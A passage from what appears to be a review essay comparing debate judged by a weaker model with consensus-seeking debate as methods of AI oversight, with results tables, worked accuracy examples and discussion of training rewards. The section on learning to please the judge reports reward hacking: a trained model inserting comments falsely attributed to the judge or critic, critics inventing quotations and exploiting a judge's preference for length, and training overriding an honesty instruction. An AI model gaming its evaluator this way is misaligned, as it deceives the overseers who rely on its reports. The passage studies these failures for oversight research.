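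Most protocols stop as soon as the verdicts match, which can happen very early. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models gave verdicts separately, then read one another's verdicts with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. In that first exchange, 11.8% of the individual verdicts flipped, compared with 0.7% in the second round and 0.1% in the third. The number of cases in which a single vote could have changed the majority fell from ten to two, then to zero. After the first exchange, replacing each model's vote in turn with the result of an outside check didn't change the majority in any of 2,037 cases.

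The moderator has good reason to keep the opening answers on record, because once the debaters have read each other's answers, their agreement may no longer show where the doubt was. That would leave a later check little to examine. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also found that a tight limit on turns made many more negotiations fail. They chose a limit of seven turns, although their models needed only about two on average to agree.

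### How much the third party decides

The word "moderator" covers roles ranging from comparing two answers to writing the answer. The important difference for the user is whether the third party can return an answer the debaters haven't accepted.

In Estornell and Liu's procedure, the third party is only a rule that compares the extracted answers, so its only influence is through what it counts as a match. GPT-4o-mini in *Learning to Negotiate* has slightly more influence, because it also decides which agreements count and therefore how long the discussion lasts.

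In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looks for defects in a piece of reasoning while a moderator runs the discussion. The moderator sees only the jurors' judgements and messages, not the problem or the solution. It chooses the next speaker, giving priority to jurors in an unresolved disagreement, and asks the chosen juror to defend or concede a specific point. At the end it lists the defects that a majority endorsed and any that one juror raised and nobody contested. It also records the dissenting views, a confidence level based on how much the jurors agreed, and the reason the discussion ended.

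A moderator kept ignorant can't easily favour an answer on the merits, but it can still put pressure on one side by choosing who has to defend what. Because it treats silence as consent, B's point about clause 31 would stand if A ignored it, but so would a false claim that nobody answered.

Some protocols let the debaters try to agree first and call in a judge only if they tie or run out of rounds. Motger and colleagues call this hybrid and found it in only 4.0% of the systems they reviewed, compared with 52.3% for collective decisions and 39.1% for judges. The remaining 4.6% use other arrangements, such as leaving the decision to the user. Among the 97 systems with a formal rule for settling the debate, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% require unanimity.

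Adding a supervising agent doesn't by itself make a group's answers more accurate. Pitre and colleagues compared groups with and without a supervising agent on the same questions. The supervised groups switched back and forth between answers less often but were wrong about as often.

Chang and Chang give their moderator much more power. It scores every argument for logic and evidence and excludes those below a threshold, which rises as the debate settles. It also weights each debater's probabilities by the quality of that debater's arguments. If A puts 80% on "yes" with a weight of 0.4 and B puts 30% on it with a weight of 0.6, the combined probability is 50%. With equal weights it would be 55%. The moderator never chooses an answer, but its weights can move the combined probability across a decision threshold. In tests on 1,500 medical cases, the full system got 77.8% of diagnoses right.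 Using equal weights lowered this by 3.0 points, and removing the evidence threshold lowered it by 5.2. The scores come from another language model, and Chang and Chang warn that the scores are stable only if that model is highly capable. This is a problem for oversight, where the third party is supposed to be weaker than the debaters.

The moderator that Hu and colleagues trained decides the most. After each round it reads the question and the debaters' current replies, then either orders another round or stops and writes the final answer. It can overrule an agreement or return an answer that neither debater gave, so it is a judge that also controls the length of the debate. They trained it on 500 school mathematics questions and 500 academic multiple-choice questions. They rewarded it for a correctly formatted reply, for the right final answer, and for stopping if at least one debater already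 had the right answer and continuing otherwise. The third reward teaches it to stop during a disagreement when one side is right, which a moderator that waits for agreement would not do.

Hu and colleagues compared ways of deciding debates between two copies of a small model, with at most five rounds. Averaged over the four benchmarks with 500 questions each, requiring consensus gave 60.7% accuracy with Llama debaters and 60.3% with Qwen debaters. The trained moderator reached 64.7% and 65.2%. Without training, the same moderator got 61.0% and 60.7%, so giving the third party a bigger role improved accuracy very little on its own.

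About three quarters of the gain with Qwen comes from one competition mathematics benchmark, where accuracy rose from 14.4% to 29.4%. Part of that rise may come from how answers were extracted and marked. The same debaters got 90.6% on school mathematics, and 14.4% looks low even for much harder problems. Competition answers are often expressions that can be written in many ways, so the automatic marking may have rejected some right answers because of their form. A moderator trained to give answers in an accepted form would then score higher without reasoning better. The moderators in this experiment were also about as capable as the debaters, so the results don't show what a weaker third party could do with the same powers.

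### When the debaters still disagree

If the rounds end without agreement, a protocol can return no answer, hold a vote, hand the question to a judge, or force an answer.

When a system returns no answer, the disagreement is still useful information. In *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), several models score an AI agent's behaviour, and the system measures disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest scores. A large gap can lead to a second round of scoring or to a discussion. If the gap remains, the system keeps the disagreement as a signal for auditors instead of forcing the models to agree. In the lease example, the tenant would get the word "unresolved" and both arguments, which is a fair reason to ask a lawyer.

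A vote between two debaters who disagree is a tie, so it needs more voters. *HCP-MAD* brings in observers who answer the question from scratch and don't see the debate. Keeping them away from it makes sense because a vote among debaters would mostly return the initial majority's answer. Pitre and colleagues found that when most agents in a group started out wrong, the group stayed wrong about two times in three, and when most started out right, it stayed right about nine times in ten.

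Jiang and colleagues hand the question to a judge. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to settle twelve debates and chose one of the two debaters' answers every time, although the questions had other options. Their analysis assumes that a judge with no ability of its own would pick between the two answers at random.

Forcing an answer can mean making the debaters continue until one gives way, or writing up a result as if they had agreed. Anantaprayoon and colleagues take the second approach when they test their models, producing a final text whether or not the negotiation succeeded. The agreement rate was about 97% by the end of training, so about 3% of the final texts would present a resolution that the two sides hadn't accepted.

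An invented set of numbers shows how the rules compare. Suppose two debaters answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 800, and 680 of those answers are right. They still disagree on the other 200, so on each of these exactly one debater is right. Assume also that:

- three observers vote, each is right on 60% of these harder questions, and their errors are independent, so the majority is right on about 65%;
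- a judge who has followed the debate picks the right side 70% of the time;
- if the protocol forces the debaters to agree, the one who is right gives in as often as the one who is wrong.

| Fallback rule | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 80% | 680 | 120 | 85% |
| Vote by three observers | 100% | 810 | 190 | 81% |
| Judge | 100% | 820 | 180 | 82% |
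| Forced agreement | 100% | 780 | 220 | 78% |

Returning no answer gives the highest accuracy but the fewest right answers, so the choice depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −*c*. The judge adds 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so using the judge is better than returning no answer only if *c* is below 140/60, or about 2.3. The limit is about 1.9 for the vote and 1 for forced agreement. No answer is better for a tenant who might lose her home over bad advice and could ask a lawyer instead, while the judge is better for someone settling a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does little harm.

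Whether the judge or the vote is more accurate depends on the assumptions. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the vote is more accurate. If the observers share blind spots and always answer alike, three of them are no more accurate than one, and the vote is right on 120 of the 200 questions instead of 130.

Pooling the answers also hides a difference that matters to the user. The judge's 82% accuracy averages answers the debaters agreed on, which are right 85% of the time, and answers the judge had to choose, which are right 70% of the time. The system can label each answer accordingly with no extra work, much as the moderator in *Reasoning Jury* records why the discussion ended.

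The fallback rule also determines how much harm a missed agreement does. Suppose the moderator misses 50 agreements because the debaters worded them differently. If the rule is to return no answer, the user loses 50 answers, of which about 42 would have been right. If the rule is to ask a judge, the user loses almost nothing, since both debaters give the judge the same answer. Under forced agreement, the debaters would keep arguing even though they already agree, and one of them might abandon a right answer. Recording a false agreement is worse, because the fallback rule is never applied and the user receives a disputed answer labelled as an agreed one.

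If the debaters still disagree about clause 31, which concerns the tenant's rent, none of the four rules gives her what she needs. Chang and Chang's system comes closer, because it turns the uncertainty left after a debate into a plan for what information to look for next.

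## Accuracy of the two designs compared

Jiang and colleagues ran the closest test to a direct comparison of the two designs. They used the same questions and debaters in an ordinary debate, which a weak judge decided, and in Disagreement Resolution, where the debaters may change their answers and nearly always end up agreeing. Disagreement Resolution averaged 62.1% accuracy and debate 49.2%. The lead is less impressive than it looks, mainly because the judges did badly in the debates.

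### The experiment

The questions came from three multiple-choice benchmarks. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert questions on more than 100 subjects. GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. For each pair, the researchers used only questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly on its own, which left 367 for the first pair and 253 for the second, 620 in all.

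The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Each judge answered under four conditions:

- alone, with only the question and the options;
- after separate arguments, where each debater made its case over five turns without seeing the other's (the researchers call this double consultancy);
- after a five-round debate, in which neither debater could change its answer;
- after Disagreement Resolution, with at most five turns.

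The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the better debater's own accuracy for comparison. An asterisk marks each lead over debate that has a 95% interval excluding zero.

| Questions | Judge | Judge alone | Better debater alone | Separate arguments | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and Claude** | | | | | | |
| GPQA (126) | GPT-4o-mini | 24.6 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 63.9 | 67.5 |
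| | Gemma | 26.2 | 60.3 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 65.9* |
| SuperGPQA (153) | GPT-4o-mini | 18.3 | 69.3 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| | Gemma | 14.4 | 69.3 | 61.4 | 52.0 | 64.7* |
| HLE (88) | GPT-4o-mini | 11.4 | 63.6 | 58.0 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| | Gemma | 20.5 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 37.5 |
| **GLM-4.6 and Kimi** | | | | | | |
| GPQA (101) | GPT-4o-mini | 22.8 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 77.2* |
| | Gemma | 22.8 | 65.4 | 45.2 | 46.8 | 74.3* |
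| SuperGPQA (72) | GPT-4o-mini | 18.1 | 68.1 | 52.8 | 41.7 | 66.2* |
| | Gemma | 18.1 | 68.1 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 66.7* |
| HLE (80) | GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 61.2 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 58.8* |
| | Gemma | 20.0 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 62.5* |
| **Average** | | **19.6** | **64.6** | **57.0** | **49.2** | **62.1** |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve rows, and eight of those leads were statistically significant. The average lead was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi but 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude. These averages count each row equally, although the benchmarks differ in size. If every question counts equally, Disagreement Resolution scores about 63% and debate about 51%.

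### Debate did no better than a coin toss

On every question, exactly one of the two debaters was right, so a judge who picked between them at random would have scored 50%. The judges in the debates averaged 49.2%, so the five rounds of argument gave them no useful help beyond narrowing the choice to two options. That narrowing also explains most of the improvement over the unaided judge, who had to choose among all the options and scored 19.6%, little better than guessing.

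On some questions the judges did much worse than a coin toss. GPT-4o-mini was right in only 32.6% of the debates between GLM-4.6 and Kimi on HLE. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this. The wrong answers to such hard questions may often seem more plausible than the right ones, or the judge may sometimes have given an answer that neither debater had defended.

Separate arguments beat debate in eight of the twelve rows, so letting the debaters answer each other seems to have made these judges less accurate. Disagreement Resolution beat separate arguments in nine rows. The researchers write that both interactive protocols generally outperform separate arguments, but this is true only of Disagreement Resolution. With GPT-4o and Claude, however, separate arguments beat Disagreement Resolution on average, by 59.3% to 56.5%.

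The result for debate should not be generalised to every kind of judge. Khan and colleagues' model judges, who could read quotations from a story but not the story itself, did much better. Jiang's judges had a harder task. They could see the whole question but lacked the expertise to tell which argument was sound, and they may have been too weak to benefit from a debate.

### The debaters decided the outcome

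GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 363 of 365 agreements between GPT-4o and Claude and in all 242 between GLM-4.6 and Kimi. Jiang and colleagues report these counts only for GPT-4o-mini, but Gemma's scores under Disagreement Resolution were within four points of GPT-4o-mini's in every row. In the debates, the two judges' scores differed by as much as 22 points, so the choice of model mattered much more for judging a debate than for reading an agreement.

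The accuracy figures and these counts give a range for how often the agreed answers were right. With GPT-4o and Claude, GPT-4o-mini returned 218 right answers to 367 questions. It overruled two agreements and settled two disagreements, so between 214 and 220 of the 365 agreements were right, or 59% to 60%. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi, it returned 172 right answers in 252 completed runs, ten of which had ended without agreement, so between 162 and 172 of the 242 agreements were right, or 67% to 71%. An agreed answer from either pair therefore had roughly a one in three chance, or worse, of being wrong.

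An overseer who always followed the better debater in each pair, Claude or Kimi, would have been slightly more accurate on average than Disagreement Resolution (64.6% compared with 62.1%). Discussion lowered accuracy for the GPT-4o and Claude pair and raised it by about three percentage points for the GLM-4.6 and Kimi pair, though that gain could be due to chance on 253 questions.

To use this method, the overseer has to know which debater is better. She could test both on questions with known answers, but she often needs debate because she has no such questions that are hard enough. The researchers also reran the comparison after dropping questions at random until each debater was right on about half of the remainder, so that always following the same debater would score about 50%. Across the twelve conditions, Disagreement Resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%, with Disagreement Resolution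 scoring higher in eleven of them. This is better evidence that discussion adds something, because here Disagreement Resolution beat both a fixed choice of debater and a coin toss.

Discussion reduced accuracy most on HLE with GPT-4o and Claude. Claude started with the right answer to 56 of the 88 questions, but with GPT-4o-mini as judge, only 34 of the final answers were right. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the exchange may have been too long for the judge to follow. That can't explain the score for Disagreement Resolution, where the judge was only relaying answers that the debaters had already agreed on. Their other explanation fits better. GPT-4o changed its answers so readily that the result depended on Claude, and Claude's confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right on these questions.

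Making the debaters more persuasive didn't improve accuracy much. In one test, a debater wrote two or four candidate arguments each turn, and the opposing model picked the one it found most convincing. This gave between 84 and 90 right answers on the 126 GPQA questions, compared with 85 without it. Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in ordinary debates. When debaters persuade each other, however, a more convincing wrong argument can persuade the honest debater to switch to the wrong answer, which can't happen when both have to keep their positions.

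### Stronger judges

For the first pair of debaters, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three judges on each benchmark by how well they answered alone. With the weakest judge, Disagreement Resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate on average. With the other two, it scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. They conclude that a stronger judge can learn from the debaters' opposing arguments, while a weaker judge does better if the debaters decide the answer themselves.

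The conclusion is plausible, but the ranking of judges behind it is unreliable because judges who are nearly guessing differ mostly by luck. On GPQA, Gemma ranked above GPT-4o-mini because it answered two more of the 126 questions correctly, yet it was much worse at judging debates, with 50.0% accuracy to GPT-4o-mini's 63.9%. The choice between the designs depends on how often a judge picks the better of two arguments, and its accuracy when answering alone is a poor measure of that.

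### When agreement beats a verdict

Let *C* be the share of debates that end in correct agreement, *M* the share that end in mistaken agreement and *N* the share that end without agreement, so that *C* + *M* + *N* = 1. Let *q* be the probability that the judge picks the right answer when the debaters defend different ones. An ordinary debate is right with probability *q*. If the debaters seek agreement and the same judge settles whatever they leave unresolved, the result is right with probability

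*C* + *qN*

Seeking agreement is better if *C* + *qN* > *q*, which means that *C* > *q*(1 − *N*). Since 1 − *N* is the share of debates that end in any agreement, *C* + *M*, the condition becomes

*C* / (*C* + *M*) > *q*

Seeking agreement is more accurate if the share of agreed answers that are correct is higher than the judge's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues' formula also covers cases where the judge rejects an agreed answer or chooses one that neither debater holds. Both were so rare after Disagreement Resolution that leaving them out changes little.

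Suppose that 60% of debates end in correct agreement, 36% in mistaken agreement and 4% without agreement. The break-even point is 60/96, or 62.5%.

| Judge picks correctly (*q*) | Ordinary debate | Seeking agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 62.8% |

Improving the judge's accuracy from 50% to 70% adds 20 points to the accuracy of an ordinary debate and less than one point to that of an agreement-seeking debate. The share of debates without agreement affects the size of the gap between the two designs, but not which one is more accurate. If the debaters rarely agreed, the judge would settle most questions under either design, and the two would be almost equally accurate.

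Jiang's results fall on both sides of this line. When GPT-4o and Claude debated, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct answer in about 59% of the debates, and 59% to 60% of the agreements were correct, so the two designs were about equally accurate. Gemma picked correctly in only about half of the debates, so agreement was nine points more accurate. Agreements between GLM-4.6 and Kimi were correct more often, and GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance on their debates, so agreement was about 18 points more accurate. These results don't test the rule, because the share of correct agreements comes from the same data, but they show how much the headline average depends on the choice of judge and debaters.

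The rule rests on several assumptions:

- The judge accepts every agreed answer. A judge who could spot some of the mistaken agreements would make the agreement-seeking design better than the formula predicts.
- The judge is as accurate on the questions the debaters leave unresolved as on the rest. They are probably harder, but if there are few of them the error is small. In the example, a judge who is right 70% of the time in general and 50% of the time on these would lower the result from 62.8% to 62%.
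- Exactly one debater starts with the right answer. If both start with the same answer, there is nothing to debate, and both designs would normally return it.
- All errors cost the same, and both debaters are trying to be right.

Because the debaters must start with different answers, the difference in accuracy would be much smaller on a full set of questions than in this experiment. If one debater is right and the other wrong on 30% of the questions, a 13-point lead on those questions is a lead of about four points overall.

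*q* is likely to be higher when the judge can check the arguments. Elasky and colleagues chose code and grid puzzles for this reason, and with a good critic their judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Similarly, in the lease example, a judge who has missed clause 31 can read it once a debater quotes it. If that let her pick the right side nine times out of ten, the debaters would have to be right in more than nine of ten agreements to do better. They might be, since a clause that is easy to check should also help them find the right answer. *q* and the share of correct agreements will therefore often rise together.

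### Consensus, votes and judges among equal models

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared decision rules while keeping the rest of the discussion the same. Three copies of Llama 3, each playing a different expert, discussed a question for up to five rounds. Under the consensus rules, they spoke in turn and each said whether it agreed with the previous message. The discussion ended when a majority, a supermajority of over 66% or all of them agreed, depending on the rule, and the last agent wrote the answer. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on one another's final answers.

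Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus is better for knowledge questions, by 2.8 points, and voting is better for reasoning, by 13.2. Both figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model, and neither is very reliable. The reasoning figure is the average of voting's leads on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, 13.1 points), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps, 0.2) and MuSR (murder mysteries, 26.4). On MuSR, the small model had trouble following the instructions both alone and under consensus. The 70-billion-parameter model did not, and its accuracy was slightly higher with consensus (60.9%) than with voting (59.6%).

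Consensus's 2.8-point lead over voting on knowledge questions is about the size of the noise. With three agents, "majority" and "supermajority" both require two agents to agree, so the two rules should score the same, but their scores differed by up to 3.5 points on individual tasks. Consensus led on all three knowledge benchmarks with the small model, but with the large one it trailed voting on one of them and its average lead shrank to less than a point.

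*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), the master's thesis on the same experiments, adds a judge, which the paper does not have. After three rounds, each agent writes its own final answer, and a new copy of the same model reads them all and writes the answer that the system returns. In the table, "alone" is a single copy of the model told to reason step by step, and "consensus" is the average result of the three consensus rules.

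| Task | 8B: alone | 8B: judge | 8B: consensus | 70B: alone | 70B: judge | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 33.5 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 27.6 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | 53.8 | 57.2 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 65.7 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 82.9 | 79.5 |
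| MuSR | 29.5 | 59.3 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 60.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 23.2 |

With the large model, one copy working alone beat both designs on six of the seven tasks. The judge and consensus scored within about four points of each other on every task except SQuAD 2.0, where the judge led by nine. Some SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer in the passage provided. With the small model, consensus was better than the judge at recognising those questions and worse at answering the rest. Kaesberg explains that under a consensus rule, a trick question has to fool several agents in a row before the group gives an answer. That would help when a tenant asks about something her lease doesn't mention.

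The agents in these experiments reached consensus with little debate, in 1.42 rounds on average, often by polishing the first agent's answer. When every agent had to draft its own answer before reading the others', average accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 58.3% to 62.8%. In Disagreement Resolution, the agents already write their opening answers independently, so their agreement should be better evidence that an answer is correct.

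Kaesberg also tested what happens when an agent reviews the final answer. Agents that saw only the answer challenged it about 20% of the time on most tasks and about 70% on StrategyQA. Agents that could also read the discussion challenged it about 10% of the time. The corrections didn't help overall, and on StrategyQA and SQuAD 2.0 they worsened slightly more answers than they improved. A reviewer that reads how the debaters reached agreement may therefore be more inclined to accept their answer, which fits GPT-4o-mini's behaviour in Jiang's experiment.

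### A legal test

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared consensus with voting on 264 questions that resemble the lease. For each question, three copies of a model discussed whether one or more given articles of the Japanese Civil Code support a statement. Consensus required all three copies to agree, or two if they had run out of rounds. In the vote, each copy ranked the proposed answers. The figures are average accuracy over three years of questions.

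| Model | Alone | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The two larger models did better with consensus and the two smaller ones with voting. Nguyen and colleagues think that weaker models adopt the dominant line of reasoning without checking it, which is consistent with the evidence on capitulation. However, scores under the two rules differed by only about six to thirteen questions out of 264, and four models are too few to establish a threshold.

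Two of the transcripts show how a discussion can help or hurt. Article 102 bars anyone from cancelling certain acts on grounds of incapacity, with an exception. A single model overlooked the exception in all three runs, whereas the group found it at once. However, the first agent to speak had already read the article correctly and the others just agreed, so the debate didn't correct a mistake. On Article 357, all three agents were right in the first round. In the second, one objected that the statement mentioned an exception that the article does not contain, and all three switched to the wrong answer. They would have kept the right answer if the discussion had stopped as soon as they agreed.

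Split votes also helped identify doubtful answers. With models of moderate ability, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time. About a quarter of the votes were split, and those were right only 48% of the time, no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending split votes to a human expert and note that forced consensus hides the disagreement. This is another reason for a moderator to keep the debaters' opening answers.

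### What equal models show about a weak overseer

Elasky and colleagues treat debate before a judge and group discussion among equal models as separate methods. The three studies of decision rules test group discussion, with either no judge or one as capable as the debaters. All the agents try to answer correctly, and the researchers didn't specifically select questions on which the agents disagreed.

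The consensus results can still be informative about oversight because no overseer takes part in reaching them. The debaters would agree on the same answers whether the person waiting for the result was an expert or a layperson. But if a judge as strong as the debaters only roughly matches consensus, a much weaker judge should usually do worse than consensus, unless the arguments give it something it can check. Jiang's experiment fits this expectation.

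Discussion is also not guaranteed to help a judge who is already as good as the debaters, as Jiang and colleagues prove with a counterexample. In it, both debaters adopt whatever the first one said at the start, and a judge who could have done better alone accepts it. The proof shows only that some bad protocol exists, but the large Llama model's results show that ordinary protocols can also do harm.

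No published experiment appears to compare a judge weaker than the debaters with a moderator that has no say in the final answer. Kaesberg's thesis has such a moderator, a program that counts agreements, but its judge is as strong as the debaters. Jiang's judges are weaker than the debaters, but they settled the few remaining disagreements and could also overrule an agreement, though GPT-4o-mini hardly ever did.

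## What each design rewards when it is used for training

When a debate's final answer is used as a training signal, it shapes what the debaters learn to do. In reinforcement learning, the training software gives a model's text a numerical reward, then updates the model to make text with higher rewards more likely. A judge-based debate rewards a debater for convincing the judge, in the hope that the truth is easiest to argue for. A moderator-based debate has no winner, so its designers have to decide what to reward.

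### Learning from a judge's verdict

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate the same kind of story questions that Khan and colleagues used, with the text again hidden from the judge. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. After that, training went as follows:

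1. Two copies of the model debate a question for two turns, and the software picks one copy to train.
2. Each time that copy speaks, it writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each. This produces four versions of the debate.
3. The judge reads each version and gives the probability that this copy's answer is right.
4. Each speech earns the judge's average probability over the versions that contain it.
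5. The update makes the model favour the better-paid speech in each pair, and the bigger the difference in pay, the stronger the push.

Suppose B's opening about the lease earns 0.7 if it quotes clause 31 and 0.5 if it only asserts that the tenant has no secure right to leave. The formula turns this difference into a target of about 80%, so the update pushes the model towards preferring the quotation about 80% of the time. B's opponent would earn 0.3 against the quotation and 0.5 against the assertion, because the two debaters' rewards add up to 1.

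After training, the model won 82.5% of its debates against its earlier version. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with trained debaters than with untrained ones, even though the reward never depended on which answer was right. The researchers also trained a consultant. After that training, the judge sided with the consultant in 50% of cases instead of 36%, but was no more accurate.

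After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories than before, while consultants quoted less, and the quotations in their second speech were almost all repeated from their first. Debaters' success with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with another judge, GPT-4o. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the training judge.

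The gain in accuracy is small, and it comes from a setting where the judge needs quotations and where debate had already done well without training. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-turn ones. The experiment supports training debaters against an opponent, but not the idea that the judge learns the truth by watching one debater refute the other.

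*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved debating strategies in a tournament that selected only for winning, and judges became more accurate as the strategies improved. The paper considers this fairly weak evidence that the best possible debaters would be truthful.

### Learning to please the judge

A model can also earn more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. This is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied it at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged.

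In the debates, one copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the comparison condition, Alice wrote solutions for the same judge without Bob's criticism. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

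| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The results after the peak matter more than the two-point gain. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is useful because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

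Some of this stability may simply come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, so Alice may also have learned to cheat more slowly. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of having a critic.

A critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but they think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, Bob learned to invent quotations. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although she too used capital letters and accusations.

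Training also overrode the instructions in the prompt. One prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirmed correct solutions. Early in training he often confirmed them, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and by the end he rarely conceded. He behaved the same way under a prompt that simply told him to argue against her. The effect could also be good. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

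### Paying for agreement

In moderator-based debate, the prompt usually asks the debaters to look for the truth together. If the reward favours something else, training may remove that behaviour.

The simplest scheme rewards both debaters whenever they agree. In the lease example, A and B would earn the full reward for agreeing on "yes", "no" or "yes, if the rent is paid up". If both open with "yes", they earn it before either has looked at clause 31. If they open with different answers, the quickest way to earn it is for one of them to give in.

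In Jiang's experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking changed its answer 48% of the time when it was wrong and 27% of the time when it was right, which gives a rough idea of what this would teach. Suppose a debater faces an opponent with these rates for up to five turns, the two always start with different answers, and the debater starts with the right one half the time. The table shows how often the debater would be rewarded under each scheme.

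| How the debater behaves | Paid for any agreement | Paid only for correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer at Kimi's rates | 97% | 69% |
| Always adopts the other's answer | 99% | 62% |
| Never changes its answer | 88% | 48% |

Rewarding any agreement makes always giving in the highest-scoring of these policies, though it scores only slightly higher than Kimi's behaviour. It also takes no effort, since the debater needn't read the lease. If both debaters always gave in, they would keep swapping answers and never agree, so two copies training together would probably settle on a rule, such as the second speaker always giving in. They would then agree every time, and their answer would be as good as the first speaker's opening guess.

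A reward given only for agreeing on correct answers favors debaters that give up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but it requires someone to know which answers are correct. *MADA-RL* (2026) uses questions with known answers to train critics that read several models' answers before giving their own. The signal for correctness is twice the difference between the critic's score and the models' average, so a correct critic gains 1.5 when a quarter of the models are right and nothing when all of them are. This is a good way to discourage copying, but developers who have an answer key can train a model on it directly and don't need an overseer for those questions.

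The lease question has no answer key, so a judge has to assess the agreed answer. Her task is harder than in an ordinary debate, because both debaters gain if she accepts it. Suppose A proposes "yes", and a weak judge would accept that 80% of the time if nobody mentioned clause 31, but 40% of the time if B quoted it. If B is rewarded only when the judge rejects A's answer, quoting the clause raises B's expected reward from 0.2 to 0.6. If both are rewarded when she accepts it, quoting the clause lowers B's expected reward from 0.8 to 0.4. B would still gain by mentioning the clause if the two could then agree on "yes, if the rent is paid up" and the judge accepted that more than 80% of the time. Shared rewards can therefore encourage honesty, but only if the judge can recognise the better answer.

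The remaining option is to use the protocol only to answer questions, without rewarding the debaters. Jiang and colleagues tested Disagreement Resolution this way and left training to future work. Their results come from models trained in other ways, so they don't show what those models would learn if developers rewarded them for agreeing.

Developers could still train another model on the agreed answers. But in Jiang's experiment, roughly a third or more of the agreements on disputed questions were wrong, and the new model would learn those mistakes. If two copies of it then debated each other, they would start out agreeing more often, whether or not they were right.

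Training models for discussion doesn't necessarily stop them from copying one another's mistakes. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a small model trained for group debate that became less accurate over successive rounds on a set of mathematics problems. In one example, more of the five copies switched to the wrong answer after reading one another's work. Wrong answers came with longer explanations than right ones, and the researchers suspect that the longer explanations dominated the discussion.

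### Training models to negotiate

Anantaprayoon and colleagues did train models to agree, on dilemmas that have no correct answer. Their case shows how a judge returns in practice. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing priorities, and trained Qwen3-14B on them:

1. The model and a frozen copy of itself negotiate over a dilemma until GPT-4o-mini finds that they have agreed or their seven turns run out.
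2. If they have agreed, the model in training writes up the result, and GPT-4o-mini, under a different prompt, scores it from 0 to 5. If they haven't, the score is 0.
3. The software repeats this eight times for each dilemma and compares each score with the average of the eight.
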